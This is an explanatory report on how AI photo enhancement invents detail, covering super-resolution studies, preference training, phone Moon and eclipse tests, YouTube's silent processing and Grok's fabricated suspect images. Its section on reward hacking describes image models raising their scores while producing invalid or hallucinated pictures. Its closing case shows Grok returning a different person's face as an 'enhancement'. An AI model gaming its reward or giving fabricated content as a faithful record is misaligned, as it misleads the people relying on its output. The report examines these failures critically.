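The hallucination score had a correlation of −0.23 with MUSIQ and −0.22 with a simple measure of sharpness. A *high* score means *little* hallucination, so sharper and better-rated pictures tended to contain more of it. According to the study, blurrier pictures have lower squared error and less noticeable hallucination. The table lists the correlation for squared error as +0.25, so it evidently reverses the sign of error measures to make a positive number mean agreement.

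Both negative correlations are weak. With a correlation of −0.23, the quality ranking accounts for about 5% of the variation in the hallucination ranking. If the two measures followed a two-dimensional bell curve, the better-rated of two random pictures would contain more hallucination about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was negative within each model, from −0.10 for Swin2SR to −0.26 for PASD, so mixing blurry models with sharp ones does not fully explain it.

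The figures show that a high quality rating is no assurance of accuracy, though they do not support the claim that attractive pictures are usually the invented ones. A developer who chose between models by quality ratings alone would have no protection against invented detail and might select slightly more of it.

The team compared the output with the true picture using DINOv2 and CLIP, two networks that convert a picture into a list of numbers describing its content. The differences between these numbers were the best available warning of hallucination, but their highest correlation with the hallucination score was only 0.35.

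The researchers next used these networks to retrain SeeSR and PASD. Their reward had two parts: the similarity in content between the output and the true picture, and a smaller term based on MUSIQ. After 200 rounds of adjustment, the versions that used DINOv2 gave these results on the 3,000 test pictures:

| Method | Accuracy (PSNR, decibels) | Quality rating (MUSIQ) | Hallucination score (5 = none) |
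|---|---|---|---|
| Simple enlargement | 25.04 | 19.86 | 4.67 |
| Swin2SR | 25.75 | 44.37 | 3.38 |
| StableSR | 23.26 | 65.92 | 3.36 |
| SeeSR | 23.68 | 68.67 | 2.99 |
| SeeSR, retrained | 23.02 | 70.33 | 3.85 |
| PASD | 23.55 | 65.54 | 2.54 |
| PASD, retrained | 22.52 | 70.21 | 3.74 |

Simple enlargement adds almost nothing, so it has the best hallucination score, but its images are blurry, so they have the lowest quality rating. Retraining brought both diffusion models much closer to that hallucination score without blurring their images, and their quality ratings rose slightly.

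PSNR fell, however, equivalent to about 16% more squared error for SeeSR and 27% more for PASD. The two accuracy measures give different results because they respond to different mistakes. A model can restore a window as a window, which improves the hallucination score, but slightly misplace its edges and reflections, which lowers PSNR. On a second set of 100 pictures, taken with real cameras instead of degraded by software, SeeSR's hallucination score rose from 2.92 to 3.69 while PSNR fell from 25.15 to 23.87.

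GPT-4o assigned all the hallucination scores in these tests, and the researchers had chosen the reward partly because it correlated with GPT-4o's judgments. A new panel of human raters would be a stronger check on the size of the improvement.

### How preference training works on pictures

SeeSR and PASD learned from a numerical reward computed for each picture. Developers can also train on choices between pairs of pictures, made by people or by programs. They often use *direct preference optimization*, or DPO, which skips the step of fitting a second model to the raters' choices. For a preferred picture w and a rejected picture l, made from the same input, it minimises

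loss = −log σ(β [log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l))]), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here p is the probability that the current model produces the picture, and p₀ is the probability under the original model. β controls how close the current model stays to the original. Before training the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and σ is one half. The loss falls as the preferred picture becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Diffusion models do not supply these probabilities directly, so researchers use the model's error in removing noise from each picture instead, treating a lower error as a higher probability.

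The formula contains no term for accuracy, so what the model learns depends on how someone decided which picture was better. Three projects, all involving phone makers' research labs, decided this in different ways.

*DSPO* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025), a project from Huawei's laboratory and the University of Science and Technology of China, generated four restorations of each degraded picture and divided them into regions such as a face or a flower. Ten image-processing specialists then picked the best and worst version of each of the 2,500 regions. Judging whole pictures had caused trouble, because the picture that was more attractive overall could contain a badly invented patch that the model then learned to imitate. The specialists also flagged automatic text descriptions that did not match the picture, and the system used those descriptions as instructions about what to avoid.

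In later comparisons with the original model and other training methods, the results of this training had average win rates of 73.6% and 75.6% among human judges on two sets of real photographs. The judges saw the degraded input, but they were asked which picture they preferred. They could reject a restoration that contradicted the input, but they could not tell when one had filled a smudge with the wrong letters.

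In *DP2O-SR*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), from Hong Kong Polytechnic University and the phone maker OPPO, used programs instead of human judges. They made 64 restorations of each of 30,000 degraded pictures and scored all 1.92 million. Half of each score came from three programs that compare the output with the true picture, and half from six that assess the output alone. They left out PSNR, arguing that it describes perceptual quality poorly. They then used the best and worst restorations of each picture as training pairs.

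The researchers applied the method to two models, one with 0.8 billion parameters and one with 12 billion. Ten people, again with only the degraded input for reference, compared each model's results before and after training on 20 scenes. They chose the newly trained version 67.5% of the time for the smaller model and 69.5% for the larger. In one published example, the larger model originally drew nine dots on the faces of dice that really showed six, and drew six after training. Training towards better-looking pictures can therefore correct an invented detail, although a hand-picked example does not show how often this happens.

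The third project, by Yi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO-SR*, also came from Hong Kong Polytechnic University and OPPO. It put PSNR into the reward, alongside MUSIQ and another program that rates quality without a reference. During training, the model makes six restorations of each input. Each one then receives a score relative to the group:

A = (R − average R of the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group)

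R is the reward. Restorations with a positive A become more likely and those with a negative A less likely.

Yi and colleagues also varied the balance between accuracy and quality from picture to picture. They gave more weight to PSNR, the accuracy measure, when most of the image was smooth, and to the quality ratings when most of it was finely detailed. They reason that viewers want buildings to be accurate and foliage to be attractive. But the program measures only the complexity of the brightness pattern, so it would probably also favour quality over accuracy for a page of small print, where a wrong stroke can change a word.

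### What happens to accuracy

It is tempting to conclude from the perception-distortion theorem that preference training must make pictures less accurate. The three projects contradict this. All of them tested their models on RealSR, a collection of real photographs in which each low-resolution picture has a sharp counterpart taken at a different focal length:

| Project and reward | PSNR, before → after | MUSIQ, before → after |
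|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, quality programs only | 25.15 → 22.55 | 69.09 → 70.19 |
| Cai and colleagues, comparison with true picture only | 25.15 → 25.33 | 69.09 → 67.07 |
| Cai and colleagues, both | 25.15 → 25.23 | 69.09 → 69.42 |
| Wu and colleagues, both but no PSNR, smaller model | 23.61 → 22.49 | 70.44 → 73.16 |
| Wu and colleagues, both but no PSNR, larger model | 23.58 → 23.49 | 69.60 → 72.77 |
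| Yi and colleagues, both, including PSNR | 25.25 → 25.48 | 69.06 → 69.42 |

The three rows from Cai and colleagues are the best-controlled comparison, because the team changed only the rule for ranking the training pictures. In these versions, programs did the ranking instead of the specialists. When they ranked pictures without using the true picture, squared error rose by about 80%, and all three other measures of similarity to the true picture got worse. When they ranked only by similarity to the true picture, accuracy improved but the quality rating fell. A combined rule improved both slightly.

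Yi and colleagues found the same pattern in a similar comparison. When the reward came only from programs that score quality, their model's restorations moved further from the true pictures. With the full reward, both accuracy and quality improved. The gains were small and not universal. On 3,000 pictures degraded by software, PSNR rose from 23.83 to 23.92, but four other measures that compare restorations with the true pictures became slightly worse.

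This is consistent with the theorem, because the original models had evidently not reached the limit.

Wu and colleagues' results show that including the true picture in the reward does not by itself keep the output accurate. Half of their reward depended on the true picture, yet the smaller model's squared error rose by about 29%. Their reference programs tolerate shifts in fine texture that PSNR penalises. One of the three programs gave the smaller model a clearly worse score after training, although it was part of the reward. The larger model gained about as much in quality but lost almost no accuracy, so the size of the loss also depends on the model.

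Preference training can therefore preserve accuracy when the reward measures it. Measuring accuracy requires a true image to compare the output with, which researchers get by degrading a sharp photo themselves or photographing the scene twice. Phone owners who rate a finished photo provide no such reference, so their ratings resemble the quality-only rewards, which reduced accuracy in both projects that tested them.

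### When a higher score stops meaning a better picture

*Reward hacking* occurs when a model raises its score without improving what the score was meant to measure. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (August 2026), Han, Liao and colleagues traced one way this happens in image models.

Only a tiny fraction of possible pixel arrangements look like pictures, and ordinary training teaches a model to produce those. Direct preference optimization (DPO) rewards the model for widening the gap between preferred and rejected examples. The model can do this by moving away from the rejected example in any direction, including toward arrangements that don't look like pictures.

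To make this visible, Han and colleagues replaced pictures with points in three dimensions. A point counted as valid only if it lay on or very close to a curved surface, and two bumps on that surface were the preferred regions. With the weakest tie to the original model, a standard version of DPO put 92% of points in the preferred regions, but none of them were valid because they lay above or below the bumps. A much stronger tie kept 88% of points valid, but only 43% reached the preferred regions.

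The team also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which makes pictures from written descriptions, using pairs of pictures ranked by whether the text in them was correct. At one standard setting, the text score rose from 0.59 to 0.70, but scores not used in training fell. Agreement with the description dropped from 0.63 to 0.46, and a predictor of human preference dropped from 8.68 to 6.83. But at a setting that made the model follow the description less strictly, the text score rose much more, and the predictor of human preference rose too.

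One remedy, from Han and colleagues, is to reward the model for reproducing the preferred examples as well as for separating them from the rejected ones. With this change, at the standard setting, the text score reached 0.87 and the other scores ended slightly above their starting values. Continuing ordinary training on the preferred examples improved the other scores more, but raised the text score only to 0.74.

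Stable Diffusion has no original scene to reproduce, so this experiment concerns validity, not accuracy. *Hallucination Score* reports a closer parallel in photo restoration. In one test, researchers trained SeeSR with a reward for low squared error and a small bonus for its MUSIQ rating. Compared with the original model, PSNR, a standard measure of accuracy, rose from 23.68 to 25.63, and MUSIQ, a standard measure of attractiveness, rose from 68.67 to 75.0. But the model's hallucination score, where lower is worse, fell from 2.99 to 1.61, the worst in the study. The same training without the MUSIQ bonus gave a score of 3.65.

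A developer using only PSNR and MUSIQ would have chosen that version. PSNR is an average, so it can miss a ruined face or word, and a program that rates quality can have flaws that training exploits. The combined rewards in the other projects might conceal similar errors, because the results were mostly checked with similar programs. The human comparisons make a large failure less likely, since people would probably have rejected obviously damaged pictures, but those judges could not detect plausible invented detail either.

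### From laboratory pictures to phones

Most of the degraded pictures in these studies came from a standard program that blurs, shrinks, adds noise to and compresses images. Researchers trained the models on pictures degraded by the same kind of program, so the damage in the tests was similar to the damage in the training examples. A phone's lens, sensor and earlier processing steps damage pictures in other ways, and a model might invent more detail when repairing damage it was not trained on.

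The share of hallucinated outputs in these laboratory tests can't be used to estimate the share of phone photos that are altered, because phones have advantages the tests removed. The models tested typically enlarged a single small picture fourfold, from 128 to 512 pixels on each side. A phone can merge a burst of frames first, which leaves less for a model to guess. Its maker can also turn generative enhancement off for faces or text, or apply it only at long zoom.

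RealSR is closer to ordinary photography because its low-resolution pictures were taken with a real lens, but it contains only 100 test pairs and does not reproduce any phone's processing. A maker could obtain true pictures for training as RealSR did, by photographing the same scene again at a longer focal length.

Researchers from Samsung, Huawei and OPPO took part in this work, so phone makers are studying both invented detail and preference training. But a published experiment is not evidence that a particular phone contains the model, or that the phone's maker chose the reward that worked best in the laboratory.

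## What tests of phones on sale show

Phone owners cannot inspect the models in their phones and rarely have an accurate picture to compare with the output. Testers therefore photograph something whose real detail they already know. The best-known example is a March 2023 test by an anonymous Reddit user, ibreakphotos, who set out to prove that Samsung phones were faking their sharp pictures of the Moon.

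### The blurred Moon

Samsung introduced a 100x "Space Zoom" with the Galaxy S20 Ultra in 2020, and reviewers were soon arguing about its Moon pictures. In 2021 the magazine Input examined them at length and concluded that Samsung was not faking them, according to Laptop Mag's *Are the Samsung Galaxy S23 Ultra's incredible Moon shots fake?*. Marques Brownlee, who runs the blind camera votes, told his viewers much the same. Daring Fireball (2023) thought it telling that nobody could get comparable 100x pictures of anything except the Moon. That was a good reason for suspicion, but the Moon might have been an easy subject because it is bright and nearly still.

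The Reddit user replaced the Moon with a picture that contained almost no detail. They shrank a sharp photograph of the Moon from the internet to 170 by 170 pixels. The Moon is about 3,475 kilometres across, so even if it filled the frame, each pixel covered some 20 kilometres of its surface. The user then applied a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The aim was "that all the detail is GONE", as quoted in InsideHook's *Samsung Phones’ Moon Photos Might Be Too Good to Be True*. The user enlarged the blurred picture, displayed it on a monitor in a dark room, and photographed it from the far end with the phone's zoom. The phone produced a crisp Moon with detail that was not on the screen.

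A blur weakens detail without wholly destroying it, so software can partly reverse it by exaggerating the faint differences that remain. The tester therefore also clipped the highlights, turning everything above a chosen brightness the same pure white, according to MacRumors' *Samsung 'Fake' Moon Shots Controversy Puts Computational Photography in the Spotlight* (2023). Sharpening cannot recover detail from such an area, yet the tester reported lunar texture there too.

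Another version put two blurred Moons on the screen, one full and one half. The phone sharpened the full Moon and left the half Moon blurred, according to HotHardware's *Are Samsung’s Space Zoom Moon Shots Fake?*. Both Moons were in the same shot, so exposure, focus and the number of merged frames cannot explain the difference. The software must have treated one area as the Moon and the other as something else. Why it did so is less clear, because Samsung says its recognition works on every phase from crescent to full. Perhaps it detects only one Moon at a time.

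### What Samsung said

Samsung responded within days in a statement added to PetaPixel's *Samsung Accused of Faking Zoomed Photos of the Moon with AI*. It described the process much as its website does, saying that the phone recognises the moon, merges frames and enhances the image with AI, and that users can turn the feature off. It denied "any image overlaying".

Most of this fits the test. Recognition explains why only one of the two Moons changed, and a learned detail step explains where the craters came from. But the test contradicts another claim that Creative Bloq attributes to Samsung, that the phone only sharpens real detail and does not generate new imagery. Merging frames does not explain the added detail, because ten frames of a blurred picture all record the same blur, and combining them mainly removes noise.

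The tests do not disprove Samsung's denial that it overlays a stored image of the Moon. A neural network can learn what lunar craters look like and draw them without storing a photograph, so a crisp result does not reveal which method the phone used. Much of the coverage missed this distinction and described the detail as something Samsung had "slapped" on. But both methods add craters that did not come from the recording, so they have the same defect for an owner who wants to know what the camera recorded.

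The test showed that the phone can add craters missing from the recording, but it did not measure how much of an ordinary Moon picture is invented. The real Moon gives the camera far more detail than a blurred copy does, so the software may have less to add. To find out how many craters the phone adds on a clear night, someone would have to compare its pictures with a telescope's.

Samsung has since said that it is improving Scene Optimiser to reduce confusion between the real Moon and pictures of it. If that works, newer phones will stop adding craters when they photograph a picture of the Moon on a monitor. They could still add craters to photos of the real Moon, so a phone that passes the Reddit test today may be no more faithful than one that failed it in 2023.

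Critics had already made a similar accusation against Huawei in 2019, saying that it inserted a ready-made Moon into pictures from its phones. MacRumors treats that as fact, while AppleMagazine's *Samsung Galaxy’s Space Zoom Moon Shots Found to Be Fake* describes it only as an accusation.

During the Samsung dispute, another Reddit user posted a long-zoom photograph of a building whose windows had turned into what looked like Korean or Chinese characters. PetaPixel could not establish which camera features had been on, so this is much weaker evidence than the Moon test. However, a picture of the same building in brighter daylight had fewer of these characters, which suggests that the software may invent more when it has less light.

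### Craters on the Sun

The French technology site Frandroid photographed the partial eclipse of 12 August 2026 from Paris with four phones, Google's Pixel 10 Pro XL, Oppo's Find X9 Ultra, Samsung's Galaxy S26 Ultra and Xiaomi's 17 Ultra. According to PC Format's *Który smartfon zrobił najlepsze zdjęcie zaćmienia Słońca?* (2026), the team used a tripod, a solar filter, automatic mode and very high digital zoom. The PC Format article relied on a machine translation of Frandroid's video and misnamed the Xiaomi model. Frandroid left out the iPhone 17 Pro Max because its zoom stops at 40x. Creative Bloq confirms that all four phones had the same filter and procedure.

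Only the Xiaomi added a lunar surface to its picture of the Sun. PC Format adds that Frandroid's favourite picture also came from a phone with AI-assisted zoom, so having AI in the camera was not enough to cause the fault.

Owners elsewhere reported the same problem. *Bad buzz pour Xiaomi* (Estimbre, 2026) describes the case of Carlos Villasante, a Spanish owner who had put a protective filter over the lens. He wrote that the phone had detected a bright sphere, switched itself into "super moon" mode and made up the whole surface. The pictures and videos he took with manual settings came out very well. Another owner reported that the false Moon disappeared after they turned Supermoon mode off, and Notebookcheck found a similar picture from a second model, the Xiaomi 17 Pro. Together, these reports make it fairly certain that the mode, rather than a defect in one phone, caused the problem.

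Nobody can work out from social media how often the phones put craters on the Sun, because people post those pictures for being funny and few would bother to post an ordinary one. None of the reports includes a reply from Xiaomi.

Xiaomi had presented the 17 Ultra as an alternative to heavy AI processing. Its communications director, Angus Ng, said at the launch that buyers had not responded well when Xiaomi emphasised AI, according to a Digital Today report citing The Verge. 91mobiles' *Xiaomi 17 Ultra camera explained* described a strategy of recording as much real data as possible, with AI processing reportedly starting only beyond 20x zoom. That may well be true of most pictures from the phone, but owners zoom in beyond that to photograph the Sun or the Moon.

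The mode had also become less visible to users. In 2023 PetaPixel described Supermoon on Xiaomi and Vivo phones as a separate mode that owners had to select. Owners who selected it at least knew that special processing would follow. By the time of the eclipse, Xiaomi's version could start by itself, so an owner pressing the ordinary shutter button might use it without ever having heard of it.

### Why a wrong answer is better evidence than a sharp Moon

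Thousands of beautiful Moon pictures settled nothing between 2020 and 2023, but a handful of cratered Suns settled the matter for Xiaomi within a day or two. The reason is that evidence supports one explanation over another only to the extent that the two predict different things. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(picture | software supplied the detail) / P(picture | recording supplied the detail)

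The ratio divides the probability of getting such a picture if the software supplied the detail by the probability of getting it if the recording did. A ratio of 1 means the picture does not help decide between the two explanations.

A sharp photograph of the real Moon is weak evidence that a phone has memorised what the Moon looks like. Suppose that a phone with a memorised Moon always produces a sharp photograph, and that a phone with excellent optics and no memorised Moon does so half the time. The photograph is then only twice as likely to come from the first phone as from the second. Checking the craters against an atlas would not help much, since a well-trained model would also put them in the right places. A photograph of the Sun that shows a recognisable lunar landscape is far stronger evidence. A phone without a memorised Moon would almost never produce one, because noise can create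 blotches but not a lunar landscape. A single genuine example is therefore enough to show that the software can supply a surface by itself.

The blurred Moon test works in the same way, because the tester knows that an accurate photo would be blurred. Unlike with the eclipse, the maker can say in its defence that the phone correctly identified the Moon in the picture, and that the craters it produced may have resembled the real ones.

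Both cases depended on unusual conditions. Solar eclipses are rare, and hardly anyone photographs a blurred Moon on a monitor. In normal use, the same processing produces pictures that the phone's owner has no reason to doubt.

### Google's generative zoom

Google itself says that its long zoom adds detail with software, so no test is needed to prove it. The feature arrived on the Pixel 10 Pro in August 2025 as Pro Res Zoom, now called Pro Zoom, and covers the range from 30x to 100x. Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action* describes a diffusion model that runs on the phone and takes a few seconds. Most diffusion models remove noise in many passes, but this one uses a single step. It starts from the shapes and colours in the zoomed picture, then fills in details that "the camera sensor couldn't physically capture on its own."

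At high zoom, the phone has a lot of detail to fill in. The telephoto camera has a 48-megapixel sensor and a lens that magnifies five times. At 30x, the picture uses only the middle sixth of the sensor in each direction, or one thirty-sixth of its area, which leaves about 1.3 million readings. At 100x, it uses one four-hundredth of the area, which leaves 120,000 readings in a grid of roughly 400 by 300. Each reading records only one colour. A burst of frames adds some information, but not enough to make up for this loss.

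Android Authority's *The first Pixel 10 Pro Res Zoom samples show up online* (2025) reports that the diffusion model leaves people out and that they get more conventional processing instead. This seems sensible, since errors would do most harm there, but it depends on the phone recognising a person in a very poor picture. Tom's Guide's *I captured these 100x Pro Res Zoom photos* found that most of the distant faces resembled paintings, but that one woman, who stood closer, gained a striking amount of detail. Conventional processing may have coped well with her because she was nearer, but it is impossible to tell without a sharp reference photograph of her.

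The unprocessed picture that the phone saves beside the processed one is useful to a tester. Both come from the same moment and light, so any difference between the two files comes from the processing.

Most of the early failures were easy to spot. Android Authority described a Reddit user's photos of a video-game display in a shop. At 100x zoom, the game characters became faceless, sharp-edged blobs, and the lettering did not resemble the English alphabet. In a picture published by CNET, a passenger jet had extremely thin wings, an engine that was not attached to its wing and a nose that seemed to belong to another aircraft. When Tom's Guide photographed about a dozen distant signs, the larger, main words were clear every time, but some of the smaller ones turned into the garbled text typical of AI images.

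That pattern makes sense because a large letter covers enough pixels to be identified, while a small one is recorded only as an ambiguous smudge. At sizes in between, the model might produce a well-formed letter that is wrong. Such errors would be easy to miss, because a wrong house number looks just as good as the right one, and none of these reviewers looked for them systematically.

### Comparison with a real long lens

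In *Here's how the Pixel's AI zoom compares to a real 100x lens*, Johnson used a Nikon Coolpix P1100 to provide a true picture for comparison. Its lens magnifies optically to the equivalent of 3,000 millimetres. For each subject, Johnson published the phone's 100x picture without AI, its 100x picture with AI, and the Nikon's picture.

At Lumen Field, a stadium in Seattle about a mile away, the AI made the numbers on signs readable and cleaned up the edges. But it almost erased the metal cladding on the side of the building and mishandled some of the writing. About a mile further on, at Starbucks headquarters, it turned lamps into windows and bent the clock on the tower. Johnson remarked that this picture seemed all right on a small screen, where most people would see it.

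The missing cladding deserves as much attention as the extra windows. Most complaints about AI cameras are about details the software added, but someone using this picture to check what the building was made of would be misled by a detail it removed. Viewers are also less likely to notice the missing cladding than an odd window, because the smooth wall left in its place looks ordinary.

In Johnson's test, the phone's image of the Moon had a spongy texture that did not match the Nikon's image. Tom's Guide got a similar result using a telescope as the reference. Many of the craters looked convincing but were not entirely accurate. Google's zoom is meant for all sorts of subjects, and in these tests it seems to have drawn generic craters. A model trained specifically on the Moon might have drawn the right ones.

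The method broke down at longer distances because warm air distorted the light before it reached the cameras, so the Nikon no longer provided a true picture. When Johnson photographed the Space Needle from about three miles away on a sunny day, the phone produced a warped tower, and the Nikon did not do much better. Heat also spoiled the view of some parked aircraft at Boeing Field, but Johnson thought the AI excelled there and might be the only remedy for such haze. The phone's image may have been more accurate than the Nikon's, since straight wings are a good guess for an aircraft, but someone would have had to look at the planes up close to confirm the finer details.

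One reviewer photographed a few subjects, so these tests show what kinds of error occur but not how often. Accuracy can also vary within a single picture, where the numbers may be right and the lamps wrong even though both look equally sharp.

People may rely on such pictures anyway. Johannsen, who reviewed the phone for the Swiss retailer Digitec, saw something on a distant hilltop where a map marked a ruin. The 100x zoom showed a tree, which Johannsen called "a definite answer". That is probably correct, because a tree and a ruin differ in their overall outline, which even a poor recording may preserve. But a model that works well on landscapes could also turn an ambiguous lump into a tree. A user could check the saved original, and if the lump is still ambiguous there, the sharper version does not establish what it is.

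### From 100x to 120x

Google announced the Pixel 11 series on the day of the eclipse. The Pro models extend the generated zoom to 120x, and a footnote in *The Pixel 11 series* (Boone and Rathi, 2026) says results "may vary" at up to that range. By the same arithmetic as before, a picture at 120x uses 1/576 of the sensor, or about 83,000 readings, nearly a third fewer than at 100x.

The new telephoto sensor partly compensates, because Google says it is 30% more sensitive to light. The total signal behind a picture at maximum zoom therefore falls by only about a tenth. At any zoom setting that both phones share, the newer one should record slightly more signal and so have to generate slightly less of the detail.

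PetaPixel's *Google Pixel 11 Pro Review* found the 120x pictures usable, at least for social media. The model still does not alter people, and it still turns writing that is too small to read into nonsense shapes. The reviewer was more surprised that Google had removed Reimagine, a function on earlier Pixels that gave access to generated imagery with one button press. To add or replace things on the Pixel 11, owners have to go through Google's Gemini assistant, a process the reviewer found convoluted. Tools for erasing and moving objects remain easy to reach.

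Google has restricted Reimagine, which altered pictures at their owners' request, and extended Pro Zoom, which invents detail for owners who may only have wanted to get closer. If the concern is silent alteration, Google made the less worrying feature harder to reach. The extension is small, though. In 2025 the reviewer for Tom's Guide would not have been surprised to see this kind of enhancement on every Pixel photograph within a year, but in Google's announcement a year later it was still a feature for very long zoom.

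Other makers may be taking a different approach. PetaPixel's reviewer thought Samsung was pushing generative AI much harder in the Galaxy S26 Ultra's camera app. A phone's features are only a rough guide to what ends up in its pictures. Testing whether the Pixel 11 Pro's pictures contain more invented detail than its predecessor's would require photographing the same known targets with both phones, and the reviews of the new phone do not include such a comparison.

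### A test that readers can repeat

A version of the Moon test with better controls needs only a phone, a computer screen and a dark room. Start with one sharp photograph of the full Moon and make four targets of the same size and similar brightness:

| Target | What a faithful picture would contain | Sign of invented detail |
|---|---|---|
| The sharp Moon | Some of the craters on the screen | Craters that are not on the screen |
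| The Moon shrunk to 170 by 170 pixels, then blurred | Soft light and dark patches | Crisp craters |
| The Moon with one large dark plain moved and one patch painted white, then blurred except for the patch | The plain in its new position and a blank patch | The plain back in its usual position, or texture in the patch |
| A plain disc | A plain disc | Any lunar surface |

The sharp Moon shows how much detail the camera can record from that distance. If it comes out as a smear, the phone is too far away or the exposure is wrong, and the other results mean little. The altered Moon helps show whether the software is sharpening the recording or drawing the Moon from memory. Software that works from the recording should keep the lunar plain where the tester put it, while software that draws from memory may move it back. The plain disc imitates the eclipsed Sun without endangering the eyes.

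The tester fixes the phone to a tripod, turns the screen's brightness down until the disc is no longer a white glare, and photographs each target with the processing on and then off. The switch is Scene Optimiser, in the camera settings, on a Samsung phone and Supermoon mode on the Xiaomi. On a Pixel, the tester compares the two files that the phone saves. If craters appear on the blurred Moon only when the feature is on, the feature is responsible. If they appear either way, the target may not have been blurred enough, or the switch may not turn everything off.

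The test is more reliable with at least ten pictures under each condition, because one picture could be a fluke. If the target stays the same, details that change from shot to shot come from noise or from randomness in the model. Details that appear every time need a comparison with the target, since a model can produce the same false detail ten times. It also helps to rename the files and have a friend mark the craters without knowing which target each picture shows.

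Finding no invented detail in ten pictures is weak evidence that a phone rarely invents it. If a phone invents detail in a fraction p of its pictures, and the pictures are independent, the chance of seeing none in n pictures is (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 10, that chance is 5% when p is about 26%. Ten pictures without invented detail therefore rule out a rate much above one in four, at the usual 95% standard, but not a rate of one in ten. Thirty such pictures lower the limit to about 10%.

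Random letters are a better test of generative zoom than the Moon. The tester has someone else print five of them on a sheet of paper, then photographs it from a distance at which the unprocessed picture is barely legible. There are nearly 12 million possible combinations, so a model has almost no chance of producing the right five by luck. Correct letters in the processed picture therefore came from the recording, while clear but wrong letters came from the model. Repeating the test with new letters at several distances shows the range in which the writing looks readable but is no longer reliable.

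Testers should also record the phone's software version, because an update can change the result. Samsung is trying to make its software distinguish the real Moon from a Moon on a screen, so a phone that adds no false detail to the one on the screen may still add it to the real one. Testing pictures of the real Moon requires a telescope and a clear night.

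## Case reports of altered pictures taken as records

Testers know in advance what their target really looks like, but in ordinary use people discover that a picture is wrong only when something contradicts it, such as the original file, a second copy or a number that makes no sense. Case reports can show that a failure happens, and often how it happens, but not how common it is, because unnoticed errors go unreported.

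### YouTube's changes to Shorts

In the summer of 2025, YouTube was altering some short videos (Shorts) after people uploaded them, without telling creators or viewers. Rick Beato, whose music channel has more than five million subscribers, thought his hair looked strange in recent videos. When he looked closer, "it almost seemed like I was wearing makeup," he told the BBC (quoted in PPC Land, 2025). PPC Land dates the first complaints to June.

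Rhett Shull, another musician with a large channel, compared the same short on YouTube and Instagram, where he had posted it. Windows Central's *It just looks wrong* reports that in a mid-August video he pointed to his guitar pickup, the strings crossing it, the logo on his shirt and his hair, all of which looked wrong on YouTube. Both platforms process uploads, so the comparison alone could not prove which had caused the difference.

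On 20 August, Rene Ritchie, who handles YouTube's relations with creators, confirmed that the company was running an experiment on selected Shorts, using "traditional machine learning technology to unblur, denoise, and improve clarity". His post, quoted in Digital Camera World's *YouTube admits to applying AI processing* (2025), began "No GenAI, no upscaling" and compared the processing to what a phone does when it records video.

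Shull's main fear was that viewers would think he was making his videos with AI, and PPC Land reports that this did happen to some creators. Those viewers were wrong about how the videos were made more than about what they showed. The Atlantic's *YouTube's Sneaky AI 'Experiment'* (2025) reports that the artist Mr. Bravo, who runs his videos through a VCR to give them a grainy 1980s look, told Reddit users that YouTube had obscured that look. Removing noise usually brings a picture closer to the scene, but he had added this noise on purpose.

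Outsiders cannot easily judge whether YouTube's processing was generative. According to Tubefilter's *YouTube gets caught using "machine learning" to tweak creators' Shorts* (2025), Ritchie later explained that the term typically refers to technologies "like transformers and large language models". His explanation leaves out diffusion models, the usual basis of generative enhancement. The Atlantic pointed out that removing blur and noise is also a fair description of what a diffusion model does, but this does not prove that YouTube used one. Samuel Woolley, who studies disinformation at the University of Pittsburgh, objected that machine learning is a branch of AI, which is true, but YouTube had denied only the use of generative AI.

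Even if YouTube's statement was completely accurate, it did not answer the creators' complaint that YouTube had changed their work without asking and that the result looked artificial. Both problems can arise with an older kind of network. The comparison with phones is also weakest on the most important point, which is when the change happens. As TechRadar's *YouTube admits it's been enhancing videos behind the scenes with machine learning* (2025) observes, a phone processes a picture before its owner sees it, whereas YouTube changed videos that their creators had already checked and approved.

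On 26 August, Ritchie promised an opt-out. On 29 October, YouTube announced another feature, which uses AI to raise the resolution of older or smaller videos, at first from below 1080p to HD. YouTube promised in *5 new features to help creators shine on TV screens* to keep the original files, let creators opt out and label the feature in the viewer's settings. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the feature would cover the web and phones as well as televisions (*YouTube to Use AI to Sharpen Millions of Lower-Resolution Videos*, 2025).

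Creators now have more control than they had that summer, but it is limited. According to YouTube's help page *Video & audio quality enhancements*, the company may still apply enhancements automatically. Creators can turn off the visual ones for a whole channel, but only from a computer and only for future uploads. Viewers can switch between the raised resolution and the original, but the page describes no such switch for changes to sharpness or colour. YouTube holds creators to a stricter standard than itself, requiring them to disclose realistic AI content. In 2026 it moved the disclosure label onto the Short itself, so viewers do not have to open a menu to find it.

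Beato had "nothing but good things to say" about YouTube after it explained itself. Other companies had also altered people's pictures without telling them. Koskie (2025), in *YouTube's AI editing scandal reveals how reality can be manipulated*, recalls that TikTok applied a beauty filter to some users' posts in 2021, and that new iPhones smoothed skin in 2018, which Apple called a bug and reversed. In 2024 the Australian broadcaster Nine News misled viewers by publishing an AI-modified photo of a state politician that showed her midriff, which her clothes had covered in the original.

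### Faces that no camera recorded

The day after someone shot and killed the political activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University on 10 September 2025, the FBI released grainy security-camera pictures of a "person of interest". Several people on X asked Grok, the site's chatbot, to enhance them. It returned sharp pictures of a different person, according to PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter*. When one user asked for even better quality, Grok produced a picture of someone who looked like Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela.

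The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Utah shared one of these pictures on Facebook as a "much clearer image of the suspect", and more than 1,000 people shared the post. FOX 13 News' *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect* compared the picture with the FBI's and found a wristwatch that appears in none of the originals and a distorted flag on the shirt. The office then added a disclaimer but refused to delete the post, saying that government agencies are discouraged from doing so. The disclaimer warned that AI might have distorted the glasses and shirt and made the skin look waxy. It did not warn people trying to identify the suspect that the face might be someone else's.

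PolitiFact noticed a Grok watermark on the picture, a sign of its origin that the sheriff's staff had either missed or not understood. Some other fakes carried the watermark of FOX 13 News, presumably because someone had fed the AI tool a picture from the station's broadcasts. A viewer who trusted that mark would have thought a news organisation had published those pictures.

On 12 September the authorities released a mugshot of the man they had arrested, and some people on TikTok and X compared it with Grok's version. One person pointed out that the mouth, chin and nose did not match, and concluded that these were two different people. Grok had created these differences, which were then taken as evidence that the police had the wrong man.

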